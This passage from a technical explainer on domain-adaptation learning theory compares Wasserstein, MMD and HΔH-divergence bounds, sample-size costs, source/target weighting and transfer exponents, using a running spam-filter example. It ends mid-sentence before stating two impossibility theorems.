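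The cost of moving probability from x to x′ is now ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, and the kernel must be bounded. The loss between any two hypotheses, as a function of x, must belong to the kernel space and have norm at most 1. Under these assumptions,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + W₁(D_S, D_T) + λ

No K appears because the functions are limited to norm at most 1, which makes them 1-Lipschitz with respect to this cost. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats these assumptions and states the central lemma in two-sided form, so W₁ limits both increases and decreases in disagreement.

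The bound's assumptions are stricter than they look. The paper defines hypotheses as functions with outputs 0 and 1. But with a continuous kernel, every function in the kernel space is continuous, so a filter that jumps between 0 and 1 is not in it. The absolute difference |h − h′| has a kink wherever h and h′ cross, which excludes it from the space of the popular Gaussian kernel, where all functions are smooth. Squared differences cause less trouble, and the later survey by Redko and colleagues lists this bound under regression.

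A bounded kernel also limits how well the cost reflects distance. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the ordinary distance between two inputs, the cost of moving probability by 0.01 is about 0.01, and the cost of moving it by 1 is 0.89. The cost is 1.41 for a move of either 10 or 100, so this version of W₁ does not distinguish large shifts from much larger ones.

### Is the Wasserstein bound tighter?

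Redko, Habrard and Sebban say that the Wasserstein distance leads to tighter bounds than earlier results. But their own proof contains a bound that is at least as tight. Write ℓ for the loss between h and h′. Since ℓ is in the kernel space, its average over a domain is the inner product of ℓ with the average of φ(x), and therefore

ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′) = ⟨E_T φ − E_S φ, ℓ⟩ ≤ ‖E_T φ − E_S φ‖

The last quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two domains' average feature vectors. Like W₁, it has a dual form, but with functions of norm at most 1 in place of 1-Lipschitz functions. To bound the MMD by W₁, the proof takes any transport plan and writes the difference between the averages as the average of φ(x′) − φ(x) over matched pairs. The length of an average vector is at most the average length, which here is the plan's transport cost, so the MMD is at most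 that cost. This holds for the optimal plan too, so MMD ≤ W₁.

Stopping the proof before the transport step gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + MMD + λ under the same assumptions. The transport step can only make the bound larger, sometimes by a lot. Suppose each domain consists of 100 equally likely emails, and k is practically 0 for any two of the 200 emails and 1 for an email with itself. Any two emails are then √2 apart, so W₁ = 1.41. The MMD is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, a tenth as large.

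The paper compares W₁ with other divergences but not with the MMD. Its main inequality bounds W₁ by the total variation distance, ½ d₁, times the largest distance between any two inputs. If k lies between 0 and 1, this largest distance is at most √2, so W₁ ≤ 0.71 d₁. This improves on Ben-David and colleagues' first bound, which contains d₁, but not always on Feng and Tian's version, which contains ½ d₁. For example, if each domain consists of a single email and the two emails are very dissimilar, W₁ is 1.41 and ½ d₁ is 1.

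W₁ compares more favourably with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be infinite when one domain contains emails that the other lacks, while W₁ stays finite. Redko and colleagues derive an inequality for the discrepancy distance, which generalises the HΔH-divergence, but they call the inequality "not very informative".

This objection does not apply to Shen and colleagues' bound, because a Lipschitz function need not lie in any particular kernel space. For ordinary distances, the MMD is at most a constant times W₁ if φ is Lipschitz, as *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains, but W₁ covers more functions than the MMD does.

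### The cost of estimating W₁

The provider has to estimate W₁ from samples. It can treat each sample as a distribution that gives equal probability to every email in it, then compute the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This avoids the main problem with estimating d₁, because two samples with no emails in common can still have a small W₁ if their emails are similar. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) finds that W₁ and the MMD are much simpler to estimate than divergences of the Kullback-Leibler type.

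However, W₁ estimates converge slowly when inputs have many coordinates. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, show that in d ≥ 3 dimensions the expected distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it is at most of order n^(−1/d), as long as extreme values are rare enough. The order is n^(−1/2) in one dimension and nearly that in two.

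For a uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube, the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and a sample of n points cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d). If we divide the cube into n equal smaller cubes, their sides are proportional to n^(−1/d). Each small cube contains no sample points with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for large n, so on average about 37% of the small cubes are empty. Much of the probability in an empty cube must travel a distance comparable to the cube's side to reach a sample point.

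For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Dimension | n^(−1/d) | Increase in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 10³⁰ times |

The MMD does not have this problem. *Embedding large subsets of Wasserstein spaces into Banach spaces* (2026) gives rates for a uniform distribution of n^(−1/d) for Wasserstein distances and n^(−1/2) for the MMD in any dimension. For 10,000 points, the MMD rate is 0.01.

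On real data, the empirical Wasserstein distance may converge faster than the number of coordinates suggests. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) show that the rate depends on the dimension of the set in which the data lie, and can be faster at first than later. Suppose no two inputs are more than 1 apart and all lie in 10 balls of radius 0.01. Up to n = 25,000, the expected distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is at most 12√(10/n), however many coordinates there are. At n = 25,000 this bound is 0.24. Beyond that, improving the estimate requires resolving differences within each ball, and the slow rate can return.

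### A faster rate with a condition attached

The finite-sample theorem of Redko, Habrard and Sebban avoids the slow rate only by requiring large samples. It replaces W₁ with its estimate from N_S source and N_T target samples and adds a margin proportional to 1/√N_S + 1/√N_T. Both sample sizes must be at least N₀·δ^(−(d′+2)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, d′ is any number above d and N₀ is a constant. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this minimum is more than 4 × 10¹⁵ times N₀.

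The condition misstates the result it rests on. In *Quantitative concentration inequalities for empirical measures on non-compact spaces*, Bolley, Guillin and Villani show that, for a distribution with sufficiently thin tails, the distance between the distribution and a sample of N points exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−cNε²), if N is at least as large as both N₀·ε^(−(d′+2)) and N₀. In their condition on N, ε is the size of the deviation, not the probability of failure.

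The difference matters because the theorem's margin comes from setting ε proportional to 1/√N. For a fixed δ, ε^(−(d′+2)) then grows like N^(d′/2+1), which is faster than N, so the condition fails for every large enough N. Choosing ε to satisfy the condition gives a rate of about N^(−1/(d+2)), slower than N^(−1/d). Bolley and colleagues say they do not know whether the exponent d + 2 is optimal. Fournier and Guillin improve on it, with a failure probability of order exp(−cNε^d) when the tails are thin, d ≥ 3 and ε is small. Redko, Habrard and Sebban mention this stronger result but keep the older one "for the ease of reading".

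It is possible to justify a 1/√N margin in another way, because the provider only needs to know that the true W₁ is not much larger than the estimate. Let g be the 1-Lipschitz function that attains the maximum in the dual form for the true distributions. The estimate is a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions on the samples, so it is at least the difference between the two sample averages of g. Since g does not depend on the samples, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. If no two inputs are more than a distance R apart, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

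W₁(D_S, D_T) ≤ Ŵ₁ + R·√( ½ ln(1/δ) · (1/N_S + 1/N_T) )

where Ŵ₁ is the estimate. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 emails from each domain, the margin is 0.017 in any dimension.

High dimension then tends to make the estimate itself too large. Two samples of 10,000 points from the same ten-dimensional distribution may be about 0.4 apart, so with K = 1 the divergence term would be about 0.8 even though nothing has shifted. Averaging over many pairs of samples of this size would not help much. Weed and Bach show that a sample's distance from its distribution varies little between samples, whatever the dimension, so nearly every estimate is too large by a similar amount.

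### Transporting labels with inputs

So far transport has involved only the inputs, and λ has covered all changes in the labels. In *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) transport pairs of inputs and labels instead. The transport cost from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is α·ρ(x, x′) + ℓ(y, y′), where ℓ is the loss and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Target labels are unavailable, so they replace y′ with the prediction f(x′) and choose f to minimize the total transport cost. Their algorithm alternates between finding the minimum-cost plan for the current f and refitting f to the source labels that the plan assigns to target inputs.

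Their bound uses a weaker version of the Lipschitz condition. Let f* be a predictor with a small joint error, and choose a slope s. Most pairs (x, x′) that the cheapest plan matches should satisfy |f*(x) − f*(x′)| ≤ s·ρ(x, x′), and v(s) is the largest share of pairs that may violate this. Suppose for simplicity that the loss is |y − y′| with outputs between 0 and 1, and set α = s. Then, apart from sampling margins,

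ε_T(f) ≤ W₁(source pairs, target pairs labelled by f) + ε_S(f*) + ε_T(f*) + v(s)

For a source email x with label y and the target email x′ matched to it, the difference between f(x′) and f*(x′) is at most the sum of three differences: between f(x′) and y, between y and f*(x), and between f*(x) and f*(x′). The first is the label part of the transport cost. The second averages to the source error of f*. The third is at most s·ρ(x, x′), the distance part of the transport cost, except for the pairs counted in v(s). Adding the target error of f* gives the bound. The source error of f does not appear because the label part of the transport cost compares f's predictions on target emails directly with the source labels.

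A hard threshold can meet this condition for most pairs, since its output differs only when two matched emails fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Courty and colleagues also describe f* as Lipschitz, but the argument above does not depend on that.

The threshold example shows that the method assumes labels move with the scores. Raising every source score by 0.2 turns the current users' scores into the new user's and moves the boundary between legitimate mail and spam from 0.5 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, all labels match and the transport cost is as low as possible. Any other threshold adds a cost for mismatched labels. The method therefore picks 0.7, but the correct threshold for the new user is still 0.5, so the filter has a target error of 0.2. If the new user's software had instead added 0.2 to every score, 0.7 would be correct. The labelled source emails and unlabelled target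 emails would be the same in both cases.

The paper's sampling margins have the same 1/√N form as those of Redko, Habrard and Sebban. They don't account for the size of H, although the method uses the samples to choose f, and a rich class can match the samples by chance. *DeepJDOT* (2018) extends the method to deep networks. In their survey, Redko and colleagues mark the paper's bound and the two earlier Wasserstein bounds as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

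### Label proportions, several sources and graphs

If the proportion of spam changes, W₁ between the source and target inputs increases, even if spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in class frequency from changes within each class. One term of its bound multiplies the change in each class's frequency by the source error on that class. The other averages the W₁ distances between source and target within each class, weighted by the target's class frequencies.

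For the filter that misses 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail, suppose the share of spam rises from 17% to 67% and nothing else changes. The first term is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, and the second is 0. Adding the source error of 2.5% gives a bound of 8.0%, close to the actual target error of 7.0%. Calculating the bound for a new domain requires the class frequencies there, and also labelled target samples if the data within any class changes.

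Yeom and colleagues then replace the within-class distances, which are hard to compute, with a training loss. But in the inequality they use to do this, the diameter of the feature space (the largest distance between any two points in it) is added to the loss. W₁ cannot exceed the diameter, so the inequality would hold without the loss, and it is no reason to think that reducing the loss reduces W₁.

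The same paper bounds target error when there are several sources, using the distance from the target to a weighted mixture of the sources. The 2016 theorem of Redko, Habrard and Sebban for this setting instead averages the target's distances to each source. The distance to the mixture can be much smaller than this average. If all of one group's mail has score 0, all of another's has score 1, and the new user receives equal amounts of both, the target is 0.5 away from each source but 0 away from an equal mixture of the two.

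*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) replaces λ with a direct measure of the change in labels. Its bound adds two terms. One is the measured change in labels times a Lipschitz constant of the loss. The other is the measured change in inputs times the predictor's Lipschitz constant and another Lipschitz constant of the loss. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives an earlier version of the bound with the same structure. Both versions allow random labels, so they can cover emails that readers label differently. Measuring the change in labels still requires labels from both domains.

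*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) considers a model that adapts in small steps through intermediate domains, and its bound sums the W₁ distances between successive domains. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least the W₁ distance from source to target, so any benefit from intermediate domains has to come from retraining the model at each step.

Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026), in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*, return to kernel spaces to bound target error for graphs, such as molecules or social networks. They keep the norm of the loss, which the 2016 paper set to 1, as a factor that multiplies W₁. They assume that each node of a graph has hidden coordinates, which determine its features and connections, and they bound the distance between two distributions of graphs by the distance between the distributions of these coordinates. Every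 node then counts as a sample, so a few large graphs can supply many samples. In their simulations, target loss fell as the graphs grew, as the bound predicts. They use the bound for "qualitative predictions" such as this one, and do not present it as a numerically tight estimate of error except under further conditions.

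## Which terms need target samples, and how many?

To evaluate the bound ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, the provider has to estimate three quantities, each from different data.

| Term | Data required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source emails | 10,000 for a margin of 1.4 points |
| Divergence | Unlabelled emails from both domains | Millions, for a guarantee with a linear filter on 1,600 features |
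| Joint error λ | Labelled emails from both domains | About as many target labels as training without the source |

The first row is the ordinary holdout calculation. The other two need more explanation.

### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues turn the estimation of the H-divergence into a classification problem. Take m unlabelled emails from each domain, mark the source emails 0 and the target emails 1, and look for the member of H that best predicts which domain an email came from. Such a model is a domain classifier. If the best one in H assigns a fraction err of the 2m emails to the wrong domain, then

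d̂_H = 2(1 − 2·err)

where d̂_H is the H-divergence between the two samples. To see why, note that a domain classifier h makes two kinds of mistake. It marks some fraction of the source sample as 1, and it fails to mark some fraction of the target sample. These two fractions add up to 2·err, so 1 − 2·err is the share of the target sample that h marks minus the share of the source sample that it marks. The classifier with the fewest mistakes therefore has the largest difference. The result requires H to contain the inverse of each of its filters, so that the sign of the difference doesn't matter.

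The formula gives a divergence of 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is perfect. The estimate of 1.796 for financial news and biomedical abstracts corresponds to a classifier that misclassifies 5% of the texts, and the estimate of 0.223 after compression corresponds to one that misclassifies 44%.

Finding the member of H with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable for most useful classes, including linear classifiers. In practice, researchers minimise a convex upper bound on the number of mistakes. The resulting classifier may make more mistakes than the best one in H, in which case the estimated divergence is too low. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this is the wrong direction, because the theorem needs an upper bound on d̂_HΔH, whereas their estimate never exceeds d̂_H, which never exceeds d̂_HΔH. A low estimate could mean that the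 domains are similar or that the domain classifier is poor.

Even with perfect training, a domain classifier from H can give too low an estimate of the HΔH-divergence. If H contains the link filter, the attachment filter and their inverses, the best domain classifier in H errs half the time, so the estimated divergence is about 0, although the HΔH-divergence is 2. A classifier that marks the emails on which the link and attachment filters disagree would separate the domains perfectly, but it belongs to HΔH, and training it means searching over pairs of filters.

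Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the first proof that computing ½ d_HΔH is hard in general. They then make the problem easier by comparing the provider's trained filter only with filters in a neighbourhood that should contain the true rule. In the threshold example, suppose the provider has learned a threshold of 0.6 and knows that the true one lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Source and target scores have the same distribution in that range, so this localised divergence is 0, while ½ d_HΔH is 0.2. For some combinations of classifier and source distribution, they can test efficiently whether the localised divergence is small. With Gaussian source inputs and a classifier built from several linear boundaries, for example, it is enough to check that the target doesn't put too much probability near those boundaries.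 Email is not Gaussian, so the provider could not use this test as it stands.

### The price of an upper bound

A high estimate from a domain classifier is much easier to trust than a low one. Suppose the provider has 6,000 unlabelled emails from each domain, trains a domain classifier on half of each set and tests it on the rest. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true difference between the classifier's marking rates is at most about 0.03 below the measured difference, so a few thousand emails can show that two domains differ.

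Proving that they are similar is much more expensive, because the guarantee has to cover every pair of filters at once. With m′ unlabelled emails from each domain, the numbered theorem of Ben-David and colleagues is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension of H. A linear classifier with 1,600 features has d = 1,601. For m′ = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3,202 × 9.39 + 3.7, or about 30,079. Dividing by 6,000 gives 5.01, the square root is 2.24, and the margin is 8.96. Since ½ d_HΔH can never exceed 1, this tells the provider nothing.

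| Unlabelled emails per domain | Margin |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 8.96 |
| 100,000 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.29 |
| 98,000,000 | 0.10 |

The margin first drops below 1 at about 727,000 emails. Almost all of the margin comes from the size of the class. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million would raise the numerator by only about 11.

The theorem is looser than its proof requires. The lemma behind it gives this margin for the whole of d_HΔH, and only half of d_HΔH appears in the bound, so the 4 could be a 2. That would reduce the margin for 6,000 emails to 4.5 and the number needed for a margin of 0.1 to about 23 million. These are still worst-case figures, valid for any two distributions whatever, and the estimate for two particular sets of users may be far more accurate than they suggest. Ben-David and colleagues leave it open whether margins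 that depend on the observed data would be tighter. (For W₁, the cost depends on the dimension of the inputs instead of on H.)

### Why estimating λ defeats the purpose

Because λ is a minimum over all of H, the provider would need to know the target error of every promising filter to find it, and measuring those errors takes labels from the new user. But a provider that knew those errors could choose the filter with the lowest one. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough target data to estimate λ accurately, "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place".

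An upper bound on λ is easier to get, because the source and target errors of any single filter add up to at least λ. But it still requires a labelled target holdout, which the provider could use to measure its own filter's target error directly.

We could also let the source-trained filter label the target emails and treat its answers as true. This makes the estimate of λ circular, since the filter has no errors on its own labels and the estimate can't exceed its source error. Wang and Mao (2022) point out a related danger in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, where the mismatch between true and assigned labels is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that does occur.

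The remaining option is to assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues do this for product reviews because some classifier with positive weights on positive words and negative weights on negative ones should work for any product. This is plausible, but unlabelled data can't confirm it.

### Adding labelled target data

Now suppose that the new user has labelled m_T emails, and the provider still has m_S labelled emails from the current users. Training on the new user's emails alone uses only relevant data, but there may be very few. Pooling everything lets the source emails dominate. Ben-David and colleagues consider all the possibilities in between by choosing the filter that minimises a weighted error:

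ε̂_α(h) = α ε̂_T(h) + (1 − α) ε̂_S(h)

Setting α = 1 uses only target labels, α = 0 uses only source labels, and α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) gives every email the same weight. Let ĥ be the filter with the lowest weighted error and h_T the filter in H with the lowest target error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + 4√K · √( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) + 2(1 − α)A

Here A is the total divergence, which is the sum of ½ d̂_HΔH, its sampling margin, and λ. The term K is 2d ln(2(m_T + m_S + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ).

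The last term accounts for the error introduced by using source data. The weighted error of any filter differs from its target error by (1 − α) times the gap between its source and target errors, and that gap is at most A. The proof applies this bound twice, once for ĥ and once for h_T.

The middle term accounts for having few labels. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) helps interpret it by allowing a separate weight for each example and treating one divided by the sum of the squared weights as an effective sample size. Here the effective sample size is 1/(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S). With 1,000 target and 2,500 source labels, it is 3,500 if all emails count equally, 1,000 if the provider ignores the source, and about 2,700 for α = 0.53.

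To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms, which amounts to minimising

√d · √( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) + (1 − α)A

When source labels are unlimited, the expression simplifies to α√(d/m_T) + (1 − α)A. This is a weighted average, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller of √(d/m_T) and A. The two are equal when m_T = d/A². With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the review data, this happens at about 3,130 target labels. Above that number, the best α is 1 no matter how much source data the provider has.

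| Target labels | Equal weighting, 2,500 source labels | Best α, 2,500 source labels | Best α, 1,000,000 source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 3,200 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |

With 2,500 source labels, the best α approaches 1 gradually. With a million, it jumps from 0.25 to 1 within about 130 target labels. Ben-David and colleagues call this jump a phase transition.

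Their formula doesn't support the second transition they describe, in which a source sample that is too small should be ignored even if target labels are scarce. Whenever m_T is below d/A², the best α is less than 1 for any number of source labels, so a small source sample still gets a small weight.

The figure of 3,130 is not a literal cutoff either, because it omits the constants and logarithms. With them restored and A still at 0.715, the cutoff is above 300,000 labels.

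### The Amazon reviews

Blitzer and colleagues first tested these predictions in 2007 on Amazon reviews, and the 2010 paper repeats the experiment with minor changes. The task was to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars). The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The classifiers were linear and used counts of common words and word pairs.

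To approximate the bound, the researchers trained a linear domain classifier and converted its loss into a distance between 0 and 1. Books were furthest from clothing at 0.780, followed by DVDs at 0.715, electronics at 0.447 and kitchen goods at 0.336. They set λ to zero, ignored the sampling margin of the divergence, and replaced the complexity term with a single constant close to the number of features. They used the same constant for every curve, because choosing it separately for each would have let them put the minimum wherever they liked.

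They then plotted the approximate bound and the actual test error against α, changing one factor at a time:

- With 2,500 source and 1,000 target labels, more distant sources led to higher test error.
- With DVDs as the source, raising the number of target labels from 250 to 2,000 lowered the error and moved the best α upwards.
- With 2,500 target labels, the best choice was to rely on the target data, however many DVD reviews were available.

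In each case the test error curve had roughly the same convex shape as the bound, and the α that minimised the bound also gave a low test error.

For books and DVDs, the distance alone is well above ½, so the bound exceeds the error rate of random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues say that the plots are not "numerical proxies for the true error" and that they had far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers. The experiment supports using the bound to choose α, at least for one target domain and a task where λ is probably small, but it gives no reason to rely on the bound as a guarantee.

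### Do distant source data stop helping?

The cutoff at d/A² comes from an upper bound. It marks where source data stop improving the guarantee, but the true error may behave differently.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study a simple problem where the error can be calculated exactly. The target data are points scattered around an unknown centre in d dimensions, with variance 1 in each direction, and the source data are scattered around a different centre a distance Δ away. The learner estimates the target centre by averaging the two sample means, with weight w on the source mean. Its expected squared error is

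w²Δ² + d( w²/m_S + (1 − w)²/m_T )

With the best choice of w, this equals the error from target data alone, d/m_T, multiplied by

(Δ² + d/m_S) / (Δ² + d/m_S + d/m_T)

This factor is less than 1 for every Δ, so source data always help. If d/m_T = 0.1 and source data are plentiful, the error falls by 50% for Δ² = 0.1, by 9% for Δ² = 1 and by 1% for Δ² = 10. This is a form of Stein's paradox, the finding that shrinking an average towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces its error.

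There is no cutoff because the loss is squared. A small weight w on the source adds a bias of only w²Δ² but reduces the variance by roughly 2w·d/m_T, so for small enough w the reduction is larger. In the 2010 bound, the bias term is proportional to w itself, so it can outweigh the benefit however small w is. Jain and colleagues say the 2010 bounds do not show the full advantage of weighting.

The best w depends on Δ, which the learner doesn't know. In this problem, w can be chosen from the data if d is at least 3. Jain and colleagues came close to the best weight in their experiments by using held-out target data. With IMDB film reviews as the target and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the source, weighted training gave lower test error than training on either data set alone, whereas the error from unweighted pooling could rise as they added source reviews. They also fit a formula that predicts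 the test error of any mixture from the errors of models trained on each data set separately.

These results don't contradict the Amazon experiment. An improvement of 1% from a distant source would be hard to see in a plotted curve.

### How many target labels is a source label worth?

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) object to the divergence itself in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. Suppose the current users' scores are uniform on [0, 2], the new user's are uniform on [0, 1], and a threshold of 0.5 is correct for both. The interval from 0 to 1 has probability ½ in the source and 1 in the target, so ½ d_HΔH = 0.5. If a filter has a source error of 0.1%, the bound on its target error is therefore 50.1%. But a threshold filter's target error is at most twice its source error, so its target error is actually at most 0.2%.

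The divergence is large because of pairs of filters that disagree on a great deal of mail, including filters that any reasonable training method would reject. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead ask how quickly target error falls as source error falls. Write E_S(h) and E_T(h) for the excess errors of h, meaning its error minus that of the best filter in H for that domain. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C and every h in H,

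E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_S(h)

In the example above, ρ = 1 and C = 2. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, the provider needs a source excess error of 0.01% to guarantee a target excess error of 1%. This can happen when few of the current users' emails have scores near the correct threshold, so the source data give little information about its exact location. The exponent can differ between the two directions of transfer, which symmetric measures such as the HΔH-divergence and W₁ cannot express.

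If there is no label noise, the lowest target excess error that a learner can guarantee from both samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

min{ (d/m_S)^(1/ρ), d/m_T }

Label noise slows both rates but doesn't change their form. Ignoring constants and the VC dimension, and assuming equal noise in both domains, m_S source labels are worth m_S^(1/ρ) target labels. A million source labels are worth a thousand target labels if ρ = 2 and a hundred if ρ = 3. ρ can also be below 1, which makes a source label worth more than a target label. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the example of a source with more of its data near the decision boundary.

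This changes the conclusion about when to ignore the source. In the 2010 analysis, the cutoff stays at d/A² target labels however much source data the provider collects. With a finite transfer exponent, the cutoff rises with m_S, and enough source data can always lower the target error further. The main condition is that the best filter for the current users must also be best for the new user. If it isn't, more source data cannot reduce the excess target error below that filter's own.

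The provider doesn't know ρ, and estimating it would be difficult. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that achieves the rate above without knowledge of ρ or of the noise. It first uses the target labels to discard every filter that does significantly worse than the best one on them, and then picks the remaining filter with the lowest source error.

They also consider a provider that can buy labels from either domain at different prices. The provider buys batches from both, doubling its spending each round, and stops when either sample alone is enough to certify the desired error. To certify the source sample, it uses unlabelled target emails to check that all filters still consistent with the source labels agree on most of the new user's mail. Under the same condition on the best filter, the total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cost of buying only from the better domain. This comparison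 uses a version of the transfer exponent that depends only on the inputs and the source's label noise.

### When both samples together beat either one

The minimum in that formula implies that a learner that knew which sample was more informative could do as well, up to constants, using only that sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, show when this is true and when combining the samples does much better.

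They define δ(ε) as the largest target excess error among filters whose source excess error is at most ε. The HΔH-divergence, W₁ and the transfer exponent all give upper bounds on δ. Let ε_S and ε_T be the excess errors that a learner can achieve in the source and target domains, respectively, using that domain's labels alone. The best general guarantee in terms of δ is min{ε_T, δ(ε_S)}, up to constants. If we use the HΔH bound for δ, with unlimited source data and ε_T of order √(d/m_T), the cutoff at m_T = d/A² reappears.

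To do better, Hanneke and Kpotufe look at filters that are good in both domains. Roughly, their second function is the largest target excess error among filters within ε_T of the best on the target and within ε_S of the best on the source. Its value can be far smaller than either of the two numbers in the minimum.

One of their examples resembles the link and attachment filters. The task is to predict a number y, which equals a feature x₁ plus noise. A second feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the source but is independent of it in the target. Each model multiplies one of the two features by a constant. Source data show that the constant is 1, but not which feature to use. Choosing x₂ gives an excess squared error of 2 on the target, and a few target labels are enough to rule it out. With a million source labels and a hundred target labels, using target data alone gives an excess error of about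 1/100, and using both gives about 1/1,000,000.

The advantage disappears if the model may use both features at once, as in ordinary linear regression. The learner can then tell from source data only that the two coefficients add up to 1, and needs target labels to find out how to divide that total, so the error again falls in proportion to 1/m_T. More generally, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that if the loss is convex and the class contains every weighted average of its members, combining the samples cannot improve on using the better sample alone by more than a constant factor. This is because averaging a good model with a bad one produces intermediate models that look acceptable on both samples.

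Work on regression with more flexible functions has found a milder form of the same effect. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the usual result is the better of the source-only and target-only rates. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (2025) examines whether combining the two samples can beat that. *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* (2026) describes when it does, in a case where source inputs become rare near one point but target inputs do not. Target data are most useful near that point, and source data elsewhere.

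Ignoring constants, these are the regions for an example with a million source labels, a function with one derivative, and a source density that falls to zero like the square of the distance from the point.

| Target labels | Effect of combining the samples |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 | No faster than source data alone |
| 4,000 to 250,000 | Better than either; source is the better single sample |
| 250,000 to 1,000,000 | Better than either; target is the better single sample |
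| Over 1,000,000 | No faster than target data alone |

The gain is greatest at around 250,000 target labels, where combining the samples roughly halves the error.

Hanneke and Kpotufe give simple examples in which three common ways of using both samples can miss these gains or do harm. Pooling fails if the source labels are reversed and outnumber the target labels, since the filter that best fits the pooled data is then always wrong for the new user. Fine-tuning, which they model as choosing the best filter on the target from those that did well on the source, fails in the same situation because the right filter did badly on the source and was excluded. Training one filter on each sample and choosing between them with a target holdout avoids this failure, but noise in the holdout can lead to rejecting an excellent source filter. With m_T target labels, the excess error may remain of order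 1/√m_T even if the source data are perfect.

Their alternative returns any filter that neither sample gives good reason to reject. If there is none, it returns the filter with the lowest source error from a narrower set that does well on the target. Up to constants, this method is never worse than using the target labels alone, and it benefits from the source data whenever their theory allows it. For linear regression with squared loss, the provider could compute it efficiently. For most other models, including the classifiers in a typical spam filter, nobody has yet shown that the method is practical.

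## Can low target error be guaranteed without target labels?

So far the provider has used the new user's unlabelled mail only to measure the divergence after choosing a filter. An algorithm could also use that mail during training, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this does not, in general, remove the need for a small divergence or a small λ, even under covariate shift.

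### Odd and even scores

Suppose an email's score is a whole number from 0 to 11, and H contains the filters that mark an email as spam if its score is below some threshold. The current users' scores are uniform on the six odd numbers, and all their mail is legitimate. The new user's scores are uniform on the six even numbers, and all of that mail is spam.

Covariate shift holds because a single rule ("even scores are spam") gives the right labels in both domains. Each domain also has a perfect threshold of its own, 0 for the current users and 11 for the new user.

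Odd and even scores alternate, so their counts between any two thresholds differ by at most one. The largest change in disagreement is therefore one sixth, and ½ d_HΔH = 1/6. But λ is 5/6, the combined error at the best threshold, which is 1. Each time the threshold passes an even score, the target error falls by a sixth, but the source error rises by a sixth when the threshold passes the next odd score.

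With 1,000 odd and 1,000 even scores, ½ d_HΔH would be 0.001 and λ would be 0.999. A provider that trains on source data will choose a threshold of 0 or 1, and its target error will be 1 or 0.999. The HΔH bound for these filters is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which is correct but vacuous.

Covariate shift allows this contrived-looking labelling rule, because no score occurs in both domains and so any labels would satisfy the assumption. Ben-David and colleagues argue that real problems are often similar. When possible inputs vastly outnumber the samples, the same input seldom appears in samples from both domains.

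### The two theorems

A learner, in the theorems, is any function that takes m labelled source emails and n unlabelled target emails and returns a filter, which need not belong to H. Both theorems have the same form:

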